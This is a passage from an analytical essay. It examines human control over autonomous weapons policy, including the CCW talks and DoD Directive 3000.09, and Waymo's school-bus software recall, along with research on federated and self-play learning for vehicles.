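Limits set in advance still work when the radio link fails if each drone can enforce them itself. A drone can enforce a time limit with an onboard clock, which needs no signal. A geographic limit is less dependable because an enemy that jams the radio link may also jam satellite positioning, and a drone that can't determine its position can't detect that it has left the permitted area. The safest response is then to stop searching for targets. A separate onboard monitor could enforce that even if the main software failed.

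The argument that human review is too slow is strong for defence against incoming drones, where the target is close and a delay may kill people. It is much weaker for a gun parked in a field, which a reviewer can often study for minutes. Jamming is a problem in both cases, but a commander attacking parked guns could approve particular ones from reconnaissance pictures before sending the drones into the jammed area. The drones could then attack only those guns. They would miss any that had moved, which would make the attack less effective, but the commander would still control what they attacked.

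### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Whether limits set in advance are enough depends on what human control is supposed to achieve. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designed or used it and understood both what it could do and their own moral responsibility for it.

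Neither condition requires a person to approve every strike, so a commander who sets careful limits could satisfy both without seeing the final picture. Approval given after three seconds may satisfy neither, because the operator hasn't really considered the target.

Both conditions become harder to meet when drones divide targets among themselves. Suppose a commander approves attacks on five guns. One gun is 80 metres from a clinic, and the commander approves that attack only because a drone with a small warhead is due to carry it out. The drones assign targets by bidding, and the drone with the shortest flight takes each one. If the drone with the small warhead crashes, its target may go to a drone with a much larger one.

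Every gun was on the approved list, but the swarm's actions did not reflect the reason for approving the attack near the clinic. To satisfy the tracking condition, the bidding rule would have to exclude any drone whose warhead is too large to use there, even if that leaves the gun undamaged.

Tracing may fail in the same attack. The commander may not know that the drones can swap targets after launch. The engineer who wrote the bidding rule knows this but has never heard of the clinic. Neither would then understand what was likely to happen, even though together they had all the necessary information. The army could fix this by training commanders on how the drones reassign targets and letting them set a maximum warhead size for each target. A record of every swap would help investigators afterward but would not protect the clinic. Longo likewise argues that people must be able to understand,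 contest and answer for what such a system does, from design to review.

The example also shows a problem with the rules that governments have discussed at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to keep a provision under which only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters. When drones swap targets, the list of targets stays the same, but the size of the explosion and the direction and timing of the attack can change. If the provision covered only the list, the strike near the clinic would comply with it.

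Some reasons to hold fire can't be built into the commander's order. Soldiers who surrender are no longer lawful targets, but a weapon that can't recognise surrender can't hold fire in response to it, however carefully the commander set the area and time of the attack.

### Demonstrations, plans and combat

Drone operators in Ukraine increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each by hand, according to experts cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026). Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they expect a person to keep the decision to strike. This is evidence of a trend, but manufacturers' expectations don't bind units at the front. The evidence also leaves open how large the groups are, which largely determines whether a person can give each strike proper attention.

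Drones have changed the war. They account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But that figure includes drones that one pilot flies into one target, so it does not measure the effect of swarms.

Accounts of how far autonomy has gone in combat differ slightly. *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, cites NPR's report that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), ABC News reported that activists told the Associated Press armed forces had used drones capable of striking independently, but only in select instances. Both accounts may be right if independent strikes are rare exceptions. Neither is evidence that a swarm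 has divided up targets and attacked them in combat without a person's approval.

The DARPA exercises were demonstrations, and their commanders never had to judge a real target. The US military has since made much larger plans. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to provide drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces.

The command does not exist yet. A memorandum issued the same day set up Project Agincourt to prepare for it by 1 October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). A day later, the Army told its staff to speed up work on autonomous reconnaissance, weapons that fire autonomously, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, aiming to field them by fiscal year 2028. Two months after Hegseth's announcement, Project Agincourt's leaders set further near-term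 deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

These documents cover organisation and purchasing. A new command could help one commander direct many drones by giving the services common software and training, but a formal chain of command doesn't show how many targets that commander could review.

### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon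 system".

The directive does require rigorous testing, which should give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it should stop the attack or get further instructions. This is close to setting limits in advance, and a swarm that obeyed the farmland order above might well comply even if nobody approved its individual strikes. The directive excludes mines, although a mine also explodes without a person choosing the victim.

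The word "appropriate" gives commanders useful flexibility. A ship's crew under attack by ten drones may need to respond in seconds, while a commander planning an attack on a radar can take an hour. But it also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the policy, since an official could argue that three seconds was appropriate in the circumstances.

Allies have chosen similarly open wording, which also does not specify how many targets one person may approve in a minute. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British doctrine also refers to meaningful human control, which is meant to come from human involvement suited to the context.

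President Trump ordered an update to the American policy in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released one by late September, IANS reported. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating because people still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition matters for swarms because if a commander approves an attack on a group of guns and the drones choose which to hit, people could reasonably disagree about who selected the target.

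Congress might also write the standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would leave "ultimate human responsibility" for force with commanders and operators. The Pentagon could not then remove the requirement by revising its own directive, though the standard would be just as vague.

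### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft UN text that would ban weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The draft also calls for testing in realistic and changing conditions, and for predictable and reliable target selection. The ICRC also wants two stricter limits.

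One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present, coming close or making contact, as well as weapons whose target profile, the description they search for, represents a person. This resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawfully attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

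The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target while they are aboard, but it regains its protection once it returns to civilian use. Software using information from when the soldiers were aboard might attack the bus after that. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, so an attack on one is less likely to depend on out-of-date information.

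In the farmland example, the ICRC's limits would allow an attack on the self-propelled guns but not on ordinary lorries that the enemy had borrowed. They would not protect the gun crews, since a weapon that searches for guns can still kill the people inside. Armies would probably find the ban on targeting people the more restrictive limit, because it would prevent a jammed drone from choosing to attack infantry. But it deals with surrender more reliably than a limit on area or time, which applies in the same way whether a soldier is fighting or has given up.

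The ICRC believes that humans should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, according to a statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). More accurate software would not answer this ethical objection. The proposed limits are narrower and would still allow some weapons to select their own targets.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

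Governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. An earlier draft from the treaty's expert group, CCW GGE (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and told states not to acquire weapons that could not comply with the laws of war.

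The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Before that, the United States and Russia had forced the group to drop a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, IANS reported. Of the report's proposed provisions, this one bore most directly on the three-second problem, but it would not have solved the problem unless it also specified what a proper review involved.

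The next conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. RBC-Ukraine listed Ukraine, China and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. The United States had asked for five more years of work towards a non-binding document.

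Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to a Guardian report that Banner and Backbone cited. The Guardian put France and Germany in the same group, but at the start of the conference NPR listed them among countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Either country may have changed its position during the week, or the two outlets may have described different parts of that position.

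Opponents of a treaty argued that existing law is sufficient because it already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Supporters replied that these duties fall on people, and that it may be hard to identify the responsible person when software chose the target. The case of the commander and the engineer shows why that concern is plausible. A treaty could help by requiring armed forces to name a responsible commander, but it would also need rules on what that commander must know.

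*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened overnight. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By about 2 am on the last night, the text no longer guaranteed a binding treaty but still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

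The conference chair confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible for the result. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled, while the Americans had looked for a compromise. Both accounts can be true, because the United States could have helped weaken the text and still sought consensus on it.

Countries agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028, but it might not be legally binding. They must agree on it by consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block binding limits. Løvold argues that countries serious about a treaty should now pursue one elsewhere. Governments did that with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which neither Russia nor the United States has joined.

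## Waymo, school buses and updates sent to every car

A commander can set new limits on an armed swarm before each mission. A robotaxi company makes a comparable decision when it releases driving software, because every car then drives the same way until the next release. In August 2025, Waymo released software that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses.

Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait when they approach a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The stop arm is a hinged sign on the side of the bus. These signals warn that children may be crossing the road.

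### How cars learn from one another's journeys

Fleet learning is the commonest way for self-driving cars to learn from one another. One car may rarely meet a school bus, but it can benefit from recordings made by thousands of others. The work usually goes round in a loop, and people can stop it at any stage:

1. Collection: the cars record camera pictures, other sensor data and their own movements. Managers can exclude a source they don't trust, such as a car with a misaligned camera.
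2. Selection: engineers or automatic filters choose useful clips, and people or software label what is in them. A reviewer who finds a loading bus labelled as parked can reject the batch.
3. Training: computers adjust a model until its predictions fit the chosen examples. Engineers can discard the result and keep the old model, although they can't easily tell from millions of adjusted numbers what the new one has learned.
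4. Simulation tests: the new software drives through recorded and invented scenes. A safety team can refuse to release a version that fails.
5. Staged release: a few cars get the software first, and managers can hold it there.
6. Monitoring: staff look for hard braking, complaints and traffic citations. They can pause the release or restrict where the cars drive.
7. Withdrawal: engineers put back an earlier version or send out a corrected one, and new recordings start the loop again.

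An operator who answers requests from cars usually has none of these powers but may be the first to notice that many cars have the same problem.

Companies commonly freeze the software between releases, so the cars record experience but don't learn from it on the road. Engineers then know which version each car is running and can test it. If 3,000 cars each kept learning separately, they would soon all drive slightly differently, and a test of one would show little about the rest. The drawback is that faults stay in the software between releases, so a car that passes a stopped school bus will probably do so again in the same circumstances.

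### The release of 20 August 2025

Waymo's software already had features to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that change, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus was still displaying its stop signals.

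The report doesn't specify whether the new predictions came from training data or from rules that engineers wrote. So the case is better evidence about fleet-wide releases than about learning, but a badly trained model would have reached the cars the same way.

Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then passed it, which the company later identified as the first known case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same day, possibly the same one. The car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and down the other side while students were getting off.

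NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report about an incident in Atlanta. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

That month, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, the company decided to conduct a recall. It filed the recall eight days later, by which time all 3,067 cars had the new software.

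### Violations before and after the fix

Austin's school district kept the clearest public record because its buses carry cameras. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place.

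Some of those five cars may still have been running the old software, since Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November. The old software can't explain Waymo's 20th Austin citation, which the company had received by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In that case, the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed, according to a statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). By mid-January the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

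The fault described in the recall probably accounts for only some of these cases. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, fewer than Austin's total alone. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objected that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed, which doesn't fit a car that waits and then decides it is in the way. The August release also can't have caused any violation that came before it. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, although the article doesn't date each one. If several faults led to the same violation, correcting one would have left the others in every car.

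The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. It later began looking at another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 9 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to check whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

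This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem grew worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the query came almost a year after the fix, so the weekly rate could have fallen even though more incidents came afterwards.

Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation.

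Waymo also defends its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer said the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, and cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Waymo may be right that its cars do better, but Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so the comparison needs violations per encounter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would help to calculate that rate.

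### An operator answers "No"

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus coming the other way. It sent an operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, but the operator's mistake almost certainly contributed, because the car had been waiting correctly until it received the answer.

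The NTSB has not described what was on the operator's screen. The question should have been easy to answer in clear weather and daylight, with red lights strobing and two stop arms extended. However, three vehicles had driven between the waiting car and the bus, and one could have briefly blocked the view. A still picture can also catch a flashing light while it is off. Four vehicles in all had passed the bus before the operator replied, which may have made it look as though traffic was free to go. Investigators could test these possibilities by replaying what the operator saw.

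The wording of the question may have contributed to the mistake. "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, so the answer alone doesn't show which the operator got wrong. Two separate questions would be clearer. The car should also have required stronger evidence to go than to stay, because a mistaken "No" could have led to a child's death, while a mistaken "Yes" would have delayed an empty car for perhaps a minute.

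Waymo could have a second operator check before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each operator is wrong once in 100 times, two operators working independently would both be wrong only once in 10,000. In practice, they would look at the same pictures and might make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller. A rule that keeps the car stopped whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm would be safer still. Waymo's cars can reject an operator's advice, although the car in this incident followed it.

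Senator Markey's concern about operators in the Philippines without American driving licences doesn't apply here, because this operator worked in Michigan. The recall, as Waymo described it, didn't address how operators interpret pictures.

An operator's mistake normally affects one car. But if a company used operators' answers to label training data for its software, this "No" would label a bus with its stop arms out as safe to pass. One wrong label among thousands of correct ones would probably do little harm, but a confusing question that led many operators to make the same mistake could do much more. Reviewers should therefore check such answers before anyone trains on them.

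### One fault in 100,000 miles

A human driver who gets a ticket for passing a school bus may learn from it, but other drivers don't. Waymo installed the same correction in 3,067 cars in 12 days. The August release had reached the fleet just as efficiently. Newer equipment doesn't necessarily protect a fleet from a shared fault. The May 2026 recall over flooded lanes, which Waymo also reported to NHTSA, covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system.

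Suppose a new release has a fault that appears once in every 100,000 miles on average. In a trial of 10,000 miles, the expected number of faults is 0.1, and the chance of seeing none is

e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

The trial would therefore probably miss the fault. If the company then installed the release in a fleet that drives two million miles a day, the fault would appear about 20 times a day. In October 2025, Waymo's fleet took a week to drive that far, so it would have had about 20 cases a week.

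The company needs to drive about 300,000 miles to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The table shows how long this takes at each stage of a release, and how many faults occur if engineers then need five days to find the cause and withdraw the software.

| Share of fleet with the new software | Faults per day | Time for a 95% chance of seeing one | Faults during five days of investigation |
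|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.2 | 15 days | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.5 days | 10 |
| 100% | 20 | 3.6 hours | 100 |

With a staged release, far fewer cars have the fault while engineers work out what went wrong. The fault is no easier to find, since the cars must drive just as many miles before it appears. Waymo's investigation took much longer than five days, and the company approved its hotfix 38 days after the first known case.

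Miles can also be the wrong measure of whether a test stage has lasted long enough. Cars that test new software at night or during the school holidays may drive 300,000 miles without meeting a school bus loading children. For this fault, Waymo would have to count encounters with stopped buses before ending a stage. Its August release took nearly a month to reach most of the fleet, and the company didn't identify the fault in that time.

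### Testing old skills and going back to old software

A regression test checks whether new software still handles situations that the previous version handled well. A simulated school bus was an obvious test for the August release. But if the test ended when the car stopped, a version that stopped and then drove on would pass. The simulation would have to keep the stop arm out for a minute or more, with children crossing and other traffic moving, and check that the car stayed stopped.

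Each real failure can become a new regression test, and the recordings from Austin would be valuable for this. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported that Waymo and the district had jointly collected data on different light patterns. This should help later versions of the software recognise buses, but the tests will still miss some situations that nobody has recorded or imagined.

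When a fault reaches the cars, rolling back the software can be quicker than correcting it. According to Waymo, the software from before 20 August did not have this fault, so the company could have removed the fault by restoring that version, without waiting for a hotfix. But the cars would have lost any other improvements made since August, including corrections to unrelated faults, and older software may not work with newer maps or servers.

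Waymo instead tested its hotfix and installed it gradually. This was a reasonable precaution against a bad fix, but some cars kept the old fault in the meantime. The last citation that Waymo linked to that fault came on 14 November, nine days into the rollout. With children at risk, restoring the earlier version first and correcting the fault later would probably have been safer, if that version was ready to run. A company can prepare for this by keeping the last trusted version on every car and practising the switch.

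### Taking away the motorway

Waymo also issued a recall over motorway construction zones, having first reported the defect on 12 June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Incidents continued after that recall too, until California's ban and Waymo's nationwide halt kept the cars off motorways, regardless of what was wrong with the software.

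Austin's school district had wanted something similar. In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped or planned to. The district said Waymo refused.

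A halt of more than eight hours a day would have cost Waymo far more in Austin than a ban on motorways, since the cars couldn't have switched to shorter trips on city streets. Some passengers would also have switched to human drivers, who pass school buses too. But a halt would have addressed every cause of Waymo's cars passing school buses, including cars that never slowed down and operators who gave the wrong answer. The district could only ask for a halt, whereas California could make Waymo leave the state's motorways.

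## Experiments in which vehicles learn from one another

Waymo could install its school bus correction across the fleet in 12 days because all of its cars took their software from one place. Researchers are also studying ways for vehicles to learn with less central control. In some experiments, cars train on their own data and combine the resulting models. In others, simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Either method could spread a useful lesson without an engineer writing it, but both make it harder to know what a vehicle has learned and where the lesson came from.

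### Averaging models instead of collecting recordings

Uploading all the video a car's cameras record would be expensive, and the video may show people who did not agree to be filmed. Federated learning leaves the recordings on the vehicle. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method for phones and other mobile devices in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A central server sends out the current model, some of the devices train it further on their own data, and the server averages the results into a new shared model.

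A model is a long list of numbers, and the server averages each number separately. If *k* cars take part, and car 1 has trained on *n*₁ examples and now has the model *x*₁, and so on, the new shared model is

*x* = (*n*₁*x*₁ + *n*₂*x*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*x*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

Suppose one car has trained on 900 examples and sends a value of 2 for a number in the model, while another has trained on 100 and sends 12. The model's new value is the weighted average, (900 × 2 + 100 × 12)/1,000 = 3, whereas an unweighted average would be 7. The weighting gives every example the same influence, whichever car recorded it, so a car that has seen only a few examples barely changes the model, even if they were rare and important.

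The method greatly reduces communication because each device trains for a while before sending anything. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a standard method that combines results after every training step.

The server also gives the operating company a convenient point of control. Each round produces one model, which engineers can number, test and refuse to release.

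### Cars that pass models to each other

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed the server in *Decentralized Federated Learning with Model Caching on Mobile Agents*. In their system, Cached-DFL, two cars that come within 100 metres of each other exchange models directly. Each car also stores models it has recently received from others in a small cache and passes on copies. It then averages the models in its cache using the weighted formula above, so it can learn from cars it has never come within range of.

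The researchers simulated 100 cars driving on a road map of Manhattan at 50 km/h, turning at random and averaging their models every two minutes. Two cars passing in opposite directions at that speed stay in range for about seven seconds, which limits how much they can exchange. In the main comparison, each car kept up to ten models, or three when the models were larger.

The cars learned to classify images rather than to drive, using three standard sets of test images showing handwritten digits, items of clothing and small photographs. In the hardest version, the researchers sorted the images by category before handing them out, so many cars received only one or two of the ten categories. A car that received only 3s and 8s, for example, had to learn the other eight digits from the rest of the fleet.

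Cached-DFL did better than direct exchange without a cache on all three image sets, and came closer to the accuracy of a central server. It helped most when the cars had very different data. In that case, allowing older copies to circulate sped up early learning but slightly lowered the final accuracy, because cars were averaging in models that other cars had since improved.

In another test, most cars stayed in one area (downtown, midtown or uptown), and a few moved between them. A cache that kept only the newest models filled up with those from nearby cars, which had seen much the same images, and it ended up doing no better than having no cache. Reserving a third of each cache for each area solved the problem, because an older model from another area was more useful than a new one from a nearby car.

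These results are better evidence of how models spread than of whether the averaged model would drive well. The simulation assumed that every exchange finished before the cars moved out of range. The proof assumes that the error is shaped like a single smooth bowl, which is not true of the neural networks the cars used. Averaging could also fail in driving in a way that tests on digits would not reveal. If one model steers left around a parked van and another steers right, an averaged model that behaves like the average of the two would drive into the van.

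### How one bad model spreads

Suppose nine cars send the value 0 and a tenth car, which has a misaligned camera, sends 10. The mean is 1, so after one round all ten cars have one-tenth of the fault. The median, or middle value, is 0, so a server that used it would ignore the faulty car's value.

The weighted formula can make the problem worse because it relies on each car to report how much data it used. If the faulty car wrongly reports 1,000 examples and the others correctly report 100 each, the average rises to 5.3.

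With a central server, an engineer can compare all ten contributions and notice the odd one, but in Cached-DFL nobody sees them all together. Wang and colleagues found that with unlimited storage and two-minute rounds, an average car held about 90 models less than 20 minutes old. A bad model could therefore reach roughly nine-tenths of the fleet in less time than it takes to call in the faulty car. Limiting each car's cache to ten models would slow the spread. Deleting old copies is of limited help, because other cars have already averaged the bad model into their own and are passing those on.

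All 100 cars in the simulation sent honest models, so the experiment did not measure how much damage a bad one would do. The damage could be large. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a small share of harmful training data badly degraded a model. Those studies include work on language models, so they show that the danger is real but not how large it is for cars.

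General defences include taking the median, dropping the most extreme values before averaging, and limiting how far any one car can move the shared model. The median works as long as most cars are sound. If five of the ten cars send 10, the median rises to 5, and if six do, it becomes 10. A fault that affects many cars at once, such as a bad batch of cameras, would therefore get through.

### When a safeguard rejects a correct lesson

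The median cannot distinguish a faulty car from one that has learned something unusual. If nine cars work in Phoenix and the tenth has just driven through its first snowstorm, the tenth car's 10 may be the right correction for braking on ice, but the median discards it just as it would discard an error from the misaligned camera.

The table gives a harsher example, in which three cars have each learned one rare lesson. Real models don't store each lesson as a separate number, but the same thing can happen to them.

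| | Ice | Flooded lane | School bus at night |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Car B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the mean keeps a third of each car's lesson, while taking the median loses all three lessons, even though all of them were correct. This is a serious drawback, because sharing is most valuable for events that a single car rarely encounters.

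Grouping the cars can help, as it did in the Manhattan simulation. If three cars work in a snowy city and two of them send 10, the median for that city is 10. But this works only if several cars in the group have had the same experience, so the median will still discard the value from the first car to meet a new hazard.

A better check is for engineers to examine the evidence behind an unusual update. They could retrieve the car's recording, or test the update on a collection of rare scenes before accepting it. Retrieving the recording gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, but that seems reasonable for a short clip of an icy junction.

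### Which model is the car running?

When cars exchange models directly, the operating company may not be able to tell which model a car was using at a given moment. A fleet of 100 cars has 100 slightly different models, and each changes every two minutes. If a car nearly hits a cyclist at 9:00, it may have overwritten the model it was using by 9:02. Most companies avoid this problem by freezing their software between releases.

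Cars could keep a record of every model they merge. With ten models per round, 100 cars would produce 30,000 entries an hour, which a computer can easily store. The record would show which cars had contributed to the model involved in the near miss, but dozens of contributions might each account for a small part of the behaviour. To confirm the source, engineers would have to repeat the training without the suspected car, which requires recordings that never left the vehicles.

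Removing a fault would also be harder. If an engineer restored an older model on one car, that car could pick up the fault again the next time it met another. The company would have to stop every car from exchanging models until it had fixed the whole fleet, including any cars that were out of contact.

One compromise is to let cars train and exchange models in the background but drive only with a version that engineers have tested and released. The operating company could still hold back software, but cars would not use what they learned in the snowstorm until the next release. For a robotaxi company with good mobile coverage, driving with untested models seems to offer little benefit. The case for using them is stronger for drones that work for weeks beyond the reach of a server.

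### Learning while everyone else is learning

Cars can also learn from one another by sharing a road. In reinforcement learning, a computer adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing what to do) to earn a higher score. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learners do this together. This is harder than learning alone because each learner's best action depends on what the others do, and the others' policies keep changing.

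Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. A car that goes while the other waits scores 1, and a car that waits scores 0. If both go, they crash and each scores −10. When other cars go with probability *q*, the average score for going is

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−10) = 1 − 11*q*

Going is therefore worthwhile only if the other cars go less than one time in 11. When they go 5% of the time, a learner averages 0.45 by going and soon makes a habit of it. But the other cars are learning the same habit. Once they go half the time, going averages −4.5, and the habit that was correct at the start of training causes crashes.

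Self-play takes advantage of this instability. The other cars are copies of the learner, so they improve at the same rate. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, calls the result an automatic curriculum, in which the situations get harder without anyone designing them. The method has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but a player in those games only has to win, whereas a driver has to cooperate with people who learned elsewhere.

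### Apple's 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

The largest published test of self-play for driving came from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow that ran 38,400 small worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covered 1.6 billion simulated km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The run cost less than $8,000, based on the paper's figure of under $5 per million km.

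One policy controlled every road user, from pedestrians to lorries. It earned points for reaching its destination and lost them for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable manoeuvres. The researchers varied the size of these rewards and penalties between road users, which made some drivers cautious and others willing to run a red light. A car could detect its neighbours' positions and speeds, but not their destinations or how reckless they were. Up to 5% of them occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason, so the policy also had to cope with bad driving.

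No human driving went into the training. The researchers then tried the policy on three established benchmarks without retraining it, and it beat the best specialised system on each:

- CARLA, a simulator with routes of 1 to 3 km and planned hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out.
- nuPlan, which recreates short scenes from recorded traffic. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes.
- Waymax, which does the same with Waymo's recordings. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes.

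Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five of those in Waymax and none in nuPlan. In most of the others, a simulated driver did something the car couldn't avoid, such as swerving into it, or the scene began with the car already in a collision (in Waymax, usually with a pedestrian). They published videos of the incidents, so others can check these judgments.

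In a longer test, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to the paper. This comparison overstates the policy's advantage because the researchers had set every simulated driver to put safety first and had reduced the random disturbances. The car therefore shared the road only with careful copies of itself, and a human driver would also crash less often if all the drivers nearby were careful.

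The benchmarks are also weaker evidence of skill in traffic than they seem. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a simple program that follows its lane and checks for collisions could score competitively on the commonly used set of nuPlan scenes. A car can do well on those scenes without negotiating with another driver over who goes first.

### From simulation to the road

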